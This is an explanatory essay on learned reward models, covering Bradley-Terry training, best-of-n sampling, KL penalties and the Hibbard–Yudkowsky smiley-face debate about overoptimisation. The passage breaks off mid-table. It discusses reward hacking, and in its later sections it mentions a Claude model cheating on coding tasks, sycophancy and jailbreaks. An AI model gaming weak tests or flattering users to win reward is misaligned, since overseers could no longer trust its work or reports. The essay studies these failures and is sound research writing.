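# Do Learned Reward Models Have Smiley-Face Optima? What Happens When AI Systems Are Optimised Hard Against Them

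## How reward models are trained and how policies are optimised against them

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgements so that it can score an AI system's outputs in place of a person. In an old thought experiment, a powerful optimiser working against such a model ends up with things that score very highly but that people reject. The standard example is a galaxy tiled with tiny smiling faces. With real reward models, do such outputs exist, does ordinary training reach them, and do they look alien or merely flawed?

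Developers use reward models because nobody can write a program that recognises a tactful reply or a good poem, but most people can say which of two they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's ChatGPT made famous, uses these preferences to train language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, breaks the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

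### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on a large number of comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses to it, usually both from a language model, and marks the better one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that these choices often combine several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, under guidelines that developers write and crowdworkers interpret. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a variant in which the labeller may declare a tie. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

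Most developers keep only which response the labeller chose and discard how strongly they preferred it. Meta added a term for preference strength when training its Llama 2 reward models, but Lambert reports that Meta removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the labeller's choice is a noisy reflection of the difference between two strengths. If r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to response A, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

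P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ, known as the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 2 points more than B. Then exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1 / 1.135 comes to 0.88, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will prefer A about 88% of the time. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice the labeller actually made:

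loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Score of chosen response minus score of rejected one | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

The reward model is normally a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number, the score. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the pairs. Developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

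The loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores widens, but it never reaches zero, so it sets no maximum score. It also depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting language model averaged zero before they could compare the reward models.

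For the smiley-face question, it matters more that the loss constrains scores only on the kinds of text that labellers compared. If every pair in the data consists of two fluent paragraphs, no term in the loss fixes the score of a page of commas. The network still returns a score for that page, as it does for any string. Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models every token in their vocabularies as a one-token reply, including scraps of computer code and variations of whitespace, and got a score for each. Scores on text unlike the training examples, which researchers call off-distribution, depend on how the network generalises. It may generalise well, since a reward model starts out as a language model with broad knowledge of ordinary text and could easily give a page of commas a low score without having seen one in a comparison. But training does not guarantee this, and we cannot tell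 from a low loss on the comparisons whether it happened.

### Two ways of pushing on the score

A language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and it answers by sampling from that distribution. In this setting, researchers call the model the policy. The reference policy is the policy before optimisation, usually the instruction-following model from the first step of the recipe.

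Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more per prompt. Experiments have used much larger values of n, and Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000.

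Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the standard deviation. The four scores above have an average of 1, so the response that scored 3 gets an upward push of about 1.6, the one that scored 1 gets none, and the two that scored 0 each get a downward push of about 0.8. The updated policy then generates a new batch of responses, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

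Because reinforcement learning updates the policy repeatedly, it can find responses that best-of-n almost certainly would not. Best-of-n only picks among samples from the starting policy, and a response that comes up once in a billion samples will almost certainly not appear in a hundred. Reinforcement learning can raise a rare response from one in a thousand to one in ten, then find variations on it that the starting policy would practically never have produced. Gao and colleagues also note that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts where the previous one ended.

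### Measuring drift and charging for it

Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each possible response has a probability under the current policy and a probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, with each response weighted by its probability under the current policy.

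A prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, is enough to see how the measure behaves. Let the reference policy give each of them 50%, and let training move the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now let the reference policy give A only 1%, and let training bring it to the same 90%. The sum becomes 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99), or about 3.82 nats, roughly ten times as much. Shifting weight between common responses is cheap by this measure, and turning a rarity into a habit is expensive. For real prompts nobody can list all the possible responses, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling from the current policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the samples.

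Standard RLHF puts the divergence straight into the goal of training. The algorithm tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where β is a number that the developer chooses. The second term is the KL penalty. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

In the earlier case, where the reference policy gives A only 1%, suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. Moving A to 90% then raises the expected reward by 0.89. The KL penalty for this move is 0.38 when β is 0.1 and 1.91 when β is 0.5, so the gain exceeds the penalty only at the lower setting. If the reward model scored A at 10, the move would raise the expected reward by 8.9, which exceeds the penalty at either setting. A high enough score can outweigh the KL penalty, so the protection the penalty gives depends partly on how high the reward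 model's mistaken scores go.

Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF systems as of 2026. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a Huawei study, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models without one. They built their safeguards into the reward instead, setting it to zero when a response ran too long, got stuck repeating itself or mixed languages.

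### Reward models, AI judges and automatic checks

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning work with any source of scores, not just a trained reward model, and developers now use two other sources heavily.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Lambert reprints an influential prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation for chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the two responses, give a brief explanation, and then choose one response or declare a tie. A scalar reward model, which returns only a number, carries its standards in its weights, so changing those standards requires new labels and more training. Developers can change an AI judge's instructions by editing the prompt, though its habits of judgement still come from its training.

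Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric starts with a requirement for exactly five distinct artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and later includes vaguer criteria such as engaging language. The judge scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into one reward. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that they make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

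In an automatic check, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests, so no judgement of quality is needed. Practitioners call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation and the policy can exploit its errors. The guide leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned rewards, because no program can test for it. Even in mathematics, a check covers only the final answer and ignores the reasoning, and the developer still has to decide whether to reward other things, such as brevity or style.

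The categories also overlap in working systems. Yu and colleagues split each task into criteria. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time shown in an image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The language model is not given the target, so it cannot copy it. An AI judge assesses the criteria that a program cannot check.

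### What developers use now

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 show that automatic checks are replacing learned reward models for reasoning, mathematics and code, while learned reward models are still used for tasks that are hard to check automatically. The best-documented case of 2025 is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Lambert, its developers ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, then added a final stage that combined such problems with preference reward models to refine general behaviour.

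A year later, DeepSeek had dropped the scalar reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and rubrics with a generative reward model for the rest. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. The model being trained is also the grader, and reinforcement learning improves it at both jobs together. DeepSeek says this arrangement makes scoring highly robust with only a small set of human annotations. A grader that shares its weights with the model it grades may also share its blind spots.

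*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in another openly documented model, but with a larger role for human comparisons. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new response is better. The developers train this reward model on preference pairs, using a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss above. They also penalise it for reaching the right verdict by faulty reasoning, which improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark they tested. On scientific and technical problems, they found that a model-based verifier beat a purely rule-based mathematics checker by 2% on average, so a "verifiable" reward can also depend on a neural network.

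Scalar reward models are still used. Lambert observes that generative reward models still tend to score lower than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks, and he continues to treat the Bradley-Terry model as the standard form. He also says preference training is mostly for teaching the style of a model's answers and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude publish far less about their training, so the balance there is harder to establish. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on scores for manner as well as correctness. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) disclosed that reinforcement learning for the GPT-5 series included a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It did not specify what produced the signal, but a trained reward model or an AI judge seems likely, since no simple program can check whether a reply is nerdy.

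## What the smiley-face argument predicts about a learned scorer

In 2001, before RLHF, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed training a scorer on human reactions and then using its output to reward a more capable machine. The smiley-face argument began as an objection to his proposal.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, instead of rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and imagined a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Under his proposal, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines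 as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether the trained network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. He also asked what would happen if a superintelligence took its values from that network: "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

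### The argument by email

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several public mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build recognisers that are more accurate than people and will not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that nobody gives the AI its code to review and hand back if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." He added that while the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so it is never corrected for making them. Once it can make them, he argued, the number of smileys outweighs its programmers' frowns.

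In his next email, Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was alleging a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He said the smiley example assumed a generally intelligent system with an absurd failure in the part that recognises humans and their emotions. He also withdrew the hard-wiring. In a design he had published in 2004, the recogniser would keep learning, reinforced by people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought this did not solve the problem, because the machine could now fill space with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of smileys. Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn this consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications.

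Hibbard (2006) put his main complaint most sharply in *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI is both intelligent enough to control the galaxy and too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

### Telling things apart and valuing them

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels match. Sorting new photographs into "smile" and "not smile" is a different task, because a photograph's pixels don't include a class label. Where a classifier draws the boundary depends on its training examples and how it generalises from them.

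He illustrated this with a small dataset. The machine trains on the items in the first two rows of the table and encounters the rest after it becomes a superintelligence. Both columns of labels fit all the training data.

| Items | When the machine meets them | Labels its makers want | Other labels that fit the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles 1, 2 and 3 | Training | + | + |
| Frowns 1, 2, 3 and 5; cats 1 and 2; boat 1; car 1 | Training | − | − |
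| Smile 4 | Later | + | + |
| Frowns 6 and 7; cats 3 and 4; galaxies 1 and 2; nanofactories 1 and 2 | Later | − | − |
| Molecular smiley faces 1 and 2 | Later | − | + |

The training labels are consistent with every possible labelling of the 11 later items, and there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, of these. The numbers are far larger for real images. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and 2 raised to that number ways to divide them into two classes.

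Testing on fresh examples may not expose the problem. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A network trained on 100 photographs classified another 100 perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the empty forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Likewise, a reward model can predict labellers' choices well on held-out comparisons by relying on features that don't predict those choices on other kinds of text.

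But counting possible concepts does not show which one a network will learn, because networks do not pick at random among the rules that fit their data. Yudkowsky himself says that the result depends on how the AI performs induction, but he seems to have underrated what that induction could achieve. *Magical Categories* ridicules the idea of training a neural network to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later became a strong player of Go, a harder game for computers, with no reward except the results of games against itself, as the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) recounts in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. AlphaGo Zero also used search to choose its moves, and the rules of Go supplied an exact score, so its success shows that networks generalise well but reveals little about how far to trust a learned scorer.

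*Magical Categories* contains a second objection that people often confuse with the first. Suppose the machine learned precisely which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Yudkowsky thought it would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. The scorer would identify smiles correctly, but smiles were never quite what anyone wanted. With reward models, the first kind of failure would be a high score for text that labellers would reject on sight. The second would be a high score for something labellers really do prefer, such as a confident tone, when the text lacks the accuracy they took it to indicate.

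### A scorer and a searcher

Hibbard's original design has the main parts of RLHF. Engineers train a recogniser on human reactions, freeze it, and then use its output to reinforce a stronger learner. In RLHF terms, the recogniser is the reward model and the stronger learner is the policy.

The smiley-face argument does not match reward-model training exactly. Hibbard's machine could act on the world to change what its recogniser saw, while a chatbot's policy produces text and receives a score for it. Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy tiled with smiley faces also depends on scores adding up, so that a trillion smileys score higher than one. A reward model scores responses one at a time, so the nearest equivalent is a policy that gives the same sort of high-scoring response to every prompt. Hibbard's proposal also has no equivalent of the KL penalty, which keeps a policy's output close to ordinary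 text.

But the resemblance is close enough to test the charge of contradiction. If a single system both judged the smiles and controlled the galaxy, Hibbard would have a point. In his design, as in most RLHF, one system scores behaviour and another searches for behaviour that scores well. The searcher may be able to distinguish a smiley from a person, but this ability does not change the score, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A highly capable searcher can therefore coexist with a flawed scorer without contradiction. Hibbard came close to granting this when he located the absurd failure in one part of the system.

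The part of his objection that survives is a forecast that people who can build a superintelligence will also have an excellent recogniser. This is plausible, and reward models start out as capable language models, although in the 2001 column "relatively simple machines" did the recognising. However, even an excellent recogniser may not be good enough for a powerful search. Suppose a scorer gives an undeserved high score to one candidate in a million. In ordinary use hardly anyone would notice. A search through a billion candidates would find about a thousand such mistakes, and it would return one of them if any outscored the best genuine answer. If they all scored lower, the search would return a good answer and the mistakes would do no harm. The smiley-face argument therefore needs a scorer that not only makes errors but also scores some of them above the best genuine answers.

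When the policy is also the grader, as in DeepSeek-V4, the grader can use everything the policy has learned about smileys. This strengthens Hibbard's objection. Yudkowsky's distinction still applies, because being able to tell two things apart does not determine what grade each should get. But a language model can follow an instruction to grade as a thoughtful person would, which lets it use what it has learned about people in a way the classifiers of 2008 could not.

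Hibbard's revised design also has a modern counterpart, in which developers collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. For text, this weakens Yudkowsky's point about timing. A language model can produce a bizarre response early in training, when it does no damage, and a labeller can mark it down. Molecular smileys can't be tried out harmlessly in this way, though someone who thought of them in advance could add pictures of them to the training data. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases.

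### Existence, reach and character

Separating the scorer from the searcher lets people test the argument on real reward models. The table lists results that would help show whether there are high-scoring inputs that people reject, whether ordinary optimisation reaches them, and whether they are alien or mundane.

| Question | Results that would support the argument | Results that would count against it |
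|---|---|---|
| Existence | A search finds nonsense that outscores the best answers people accept | Determined searches, by several methods, keep returning answers that people like |
| Reach | Standard best-of-n or reinforcement learning ends in such outputs, and more optimisation makes matters worse | Quality rises or levels off under heavy optimisation, and only purpose-built searches find the bad inputs |
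| Character | The top-scoring outputs are things no labeller would have chosen, such as strings of symbols | The top-scoring outputs have familiar faults, such as padding or flattery, that labellers sometimes reward |

A single nonsense string that scores higher than every good answer proves that such inputs exist, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist, because the search may have been too weak.

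Yudkowsky expected Hibbard's machine to behave well at first, while pleasing its programmers was the only way it could obtain smiles. Both sides would therefore predict a well-behaved chatbot under light optimisation, so observing one is weak evidence for either. How quality changes as optimisation gets stronger, and whether better reward models can withstand more of it, are more informative.

Overoptimisation could still be harmful if its results were mundane in character. A policy that flatters every user is a bad product, and may be dangerous if people rely on it for medical or political advice. But a mundane result would suggest that the scorer had learned roughly what labellers respond to, including their weaknesses, which is closer to Yudkowsky's second objection than to his first. The failures would also be easier to spot and describe, so developers would have a better chance of correcting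 them.

### The disagreement about squiggles

In a 2018 online exchange with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, Yudkowsky made a more general prediction. He expected "weird squiggles" to exist in any function that a network learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. A squiggle is an input unlike the training examples that the network treats as a typical member of the class, though people would not. His evidence was the adversarial inputs that researchers had already found for image classifiers. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) quotes both Yudkowsky and Christiano.

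Yudkowsky predicted that by the time people were trying to build general AI, every competitive training method would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them by itself. He did not claim that removing them was impossible, and he favoured trying. He would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial inputs, a billion dollars if Goodfellow thought he could use it productively.

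Christiano's best guess was that the problem came from networks and datasets that were too small. Classifying every altered version of a natural image correctly takes more capacity, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he thought adversarial training would probably work, meaning that developers search for inputs that fool the network and train it to classify them correctly. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

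These two predictions are about slightly different things. Christiano was talking about perturbations of natural images, which are usually so small that the correct label stays the same, but a molecular smiley is not a slightly altered photograph of a happy person. A commenter on Davis's essay raised a related difficulty with adversarial training, which needs a description of what the attacker may do and a supply of correct labels. If the attacker is a superintelligence rearranging the world, it is hard to say what is off limits, and the labels would have to come from people, who are slow and may have squiggles of their own.

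Davis, who disclaims expertise, thought that experiments with adversarially trained image classifiers gave some support to Christiano. He also noted that learned systems seldom leave out an essential feature. For example, image generators do not leave the nostrils off faces. He still worried that a function that scores natural inputs correctly almost every time might be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

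If Christiano is right, a large enough reward model, trained on its own mistakes, should end up giving its highest scores to responses that people accept. If Yudkowsky is right, each round of this training will remove the squiggles that the last search found but leave others for a stronger search to find.

### Pope's objections

Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would have worked, but he does not think the smiley-face argument refutes it. He thinks the argument relies on a false claim about what reinforcement learning eventually produces. Reward makes a network more likely to repeat the kinds of thinking that preceded the reward. A trained policy need not itself aim at reward. Its goals depend on which rewards it received and what it was thinking and doing at the time. On this account, a machine that earned its rewards by making people happy has no particular reason to want molecular smileys,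 even if its scorer would have given them the highest score.

Pope also denies that a system needs flawless values. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, but we do not conclude that everyone has bad values, partly because people try to avoid being tortured. For him, the important thing is whether a system steers towards or away from inputs that would break its values. He thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 already showed a weak preference against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its rules.

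These points count against the idea that a policy schemes to find its scorer's blind spots. They count less against the idea that optimisation can find those blind spots without any intent. Best-of-n sampling will return a squiggle if one scores highest, and reinforcement learning will make a high-scoring squiggle more common once the policy has produced it by chance. Pope's case is strongest where the policy never produces such a response, since training cannot reinforce what never occurs. Whether optimisation reaches the scorer's errors therefore depends on how widely the policy explores and how high the errors score within that range.

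In the same essay, Pope's advice for avoiding bad habits in AI systems is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He adds that this is not easy, because modern reinforcement learning often uses learned reward functions whose exact shape their creators do not know.

### Alien drives or human faults

Yudkowsky has since moved the argument from the scorer to the trained AI, so the bad category is now in what the AI itself likes. In a 2023 interview that Pope quotes, he offered a "very unreliable wild guess" that a model trained hard to predict humans might come to like "tiny, little pseudo-things that meet the definition of human" and are much easier to predict than people.

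*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly out of line with ours, however its makers train it (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). The book's online appendix lists cases that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as signs of "alien drives", including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They also argue that the strange behaviour of current models under jailbreaks is a reasonable guide to what smarter models would do in a new environment.

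Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they report that critics say its work will destroy the world. They answer that every item on the list is a human failing, since Hitler was a real person and people cheat and flatter all the time. They say jailbreaks are little evidence about future systems, because we have no reason to expect those systems' inputs to be selected adversarially. They also complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about present-day AI and explains each observation only after the fact.

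They have the stronger argument about the character of these faults. Sycophancy and cheating are not much like molecular smileys, and on a theory of alien drives we should have expected something stranger. But a fault that looks human need not have a human cause. A model that cheats on a coding task may have learned to do so because cheating passes weak tests. In that case, errors in the score produced the behaviour, and its resemblance to a dishonest programmer is incidental. The items on the list also describe what policies did, in products and in test scenarios, so we cannot infer from them what a reward model would score highest if someone searched it thoroughly.

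The point about environments is sound for a chatbot whose users mostly ask ordinary questions, but a reward model's situation is different. It scores the policy's outputs, and optimisation favours the highest-scoring ones, including those it overrates by mistake. This selection is adversarial in effect, even though nobody intends an attack. Best-of-n sampling with a large n is a mild form of it.

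## Theory: how far best-of-n sampling and KL penalties let a policy move

Fairly simple mathematics shows how limited best-of-n sampling and KL-penalised reinforcement learning are as search methods. The results mostly concern which outputs a policy can reach. A reward model may give some string of gibberish a very high score, but a policy that almost never writes gibberish may have no practical way of producing that string.

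### The n-fold cap

Suppose the reference policy produces a response with probability p. Best-of-n can return that response only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × p. Best-of-n therefore makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however high the reward model scores it.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given response when no two responses tie. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that response, and G the probability that the draw scores strictly lower, so F − G = p. The response is selected when no draw beats it and at least one draw matches it, which has probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Since F and G lie between 0 and 1, this is at most n(F − G) = np.

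The cap is severe for gibberish. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that an open reward model scores highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama 2 7B-chat, or a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁵⁸². Best-of-60,000, the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran, could raise that log-probability by at most 11 nats, so sampling would still almost never produce the string.

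However, the cap applies to groups of responses as well as to single ones, and a group can be far more common than any of its members. Suppose one in a million replies from the reference policy is some kind of nonsense that the reward model scores above every good answer. Best-of-60,000 then returns nonsense about 6% of the time. Sampling at this scale still won't find strings of random tokens, but it may find replies that get stuck repeating a phrase.

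The same reasoning gives the KL divergence. Rank all possible responses by score, and describe each by its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1. The percentile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

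log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).

Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence comes to log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Most that best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by | KL divergence from the formula, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, grows without limit as n increases. For long replies the difference hardly matters. If no single reply has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by less than 0.002 nats at n = 1,000.

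### Why a large n can still do harm

The cap limits best-of-n to responses that the reference policy could plausibly have written. The reward model makes errors on those responses too, and best-of-n tends to select the ones it scores too high.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward model's error on the responses that best-of-n selects. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary responses from the reference policy. Because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, the average squared error among the selected responses is at most n × ε², and the typical error is at most √n × ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the typical error could reach 0.2 at n = 16. At n = 400 the bound reaches 1, the largest error possible on this scale, so it no longer guarantees anything.

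A larger n also helps, because the pool is more likely to contain a really good answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from a better comparison policy by

C/n + √n × ε,

where C is large if the reference policy rarely writes the kind of answer that the comparison policy gives. The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, so the best n lies somewhere in between. They also constructed cases in which best-of-n really does lose about √n × ε, so a cleverer proof could not remove that term in general.

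They then tested best-of-8,192 on grade-school mathematics problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini to write the answers. With a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose at first as n increased, but ended 5.6% below that of a single draw. Larger reward models did better, with gains of 4.1% at 2 billion parameters, 12.1% at 3 billion and 13.1% at 7 billion. Every candidate was an ordinary sample from Phi-3-Mini, so the weak reward model's failure was presumably the mundane one of selecting wrong arithmetic rather than gibberish.

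Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that as n grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Their name for the theorem, "inevitability of reward hacking", overstates the result, which also allows quality to improve steadily. If quality does peak, it peaks only once, so a developer with a sample of trusted scores can find the peak and stop there.

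In one of their experiments, the proxy agreed with true quality on 95% of responses and disagreed with it on the 5% that scored highest. By n = 50, stopping early or choosing less greedily gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. A rough check supports this, since 50 draws have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one response from the top 5%. A reward model that is accurate on nearly all responses can therefore still mislead a modest search if its errors are among the responses it scores highest.

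Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n needs replacing. Huang and colleagues showed that even with the ideal n, it can fall short of the best achievable average reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that average reward is an artificial target when labellers only compare pairs of responses. They prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal when judged by win rate, the share of comparisons that a method's responses win. But they agree that it degrades when n is too large, and they propose a variant that adds a penalty on unlikely responses. The variant's guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

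### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n sampling, has no n-fold cap on how much it can raise a response's probability. If the developer only maximises expected reward, the ideal policy gives the highest-scoring response every time. This is the policy imagined in the smiley-face argument. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that such a collapse would be unwelcome even with a perfect reward model, because the language model could write only one thing.

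The KL penalty changes the ideal policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. In this notation, the KL-penalised objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Now define a new policy π* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

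π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, the policy being trained. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal KL-penalised policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces this proof and notes that it is an old result in control theory.

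In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A a probability of 1% and B 99%, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies A's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and A's probability rises to 99.6%. With β at 0.5, the factor is only e², and A's probability rises to 7%.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. A response that is very improbable under the prior needs very strong evidence to become likely. On this reading, KL-penalised training uses the reward to adjust a model of human text, rather than searching for whatever scores highest.

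Under the formula, a response with a higher reward overtakes a more probable one when its reward lead exceeds β times the gap between their log-probabilities. If an ordinary answer has a log-probability of −150 nats, the gibberish string that Kwa and colleagues found is 1,190 nats less likely. For comparison, suppose that opening the ordinary answer with a compliment makes it 5 nats less likely.

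| β | Reward lead needed by an answer with a compliment (5 nats) | Reward lead needed by gibberish (1,190 nats) |
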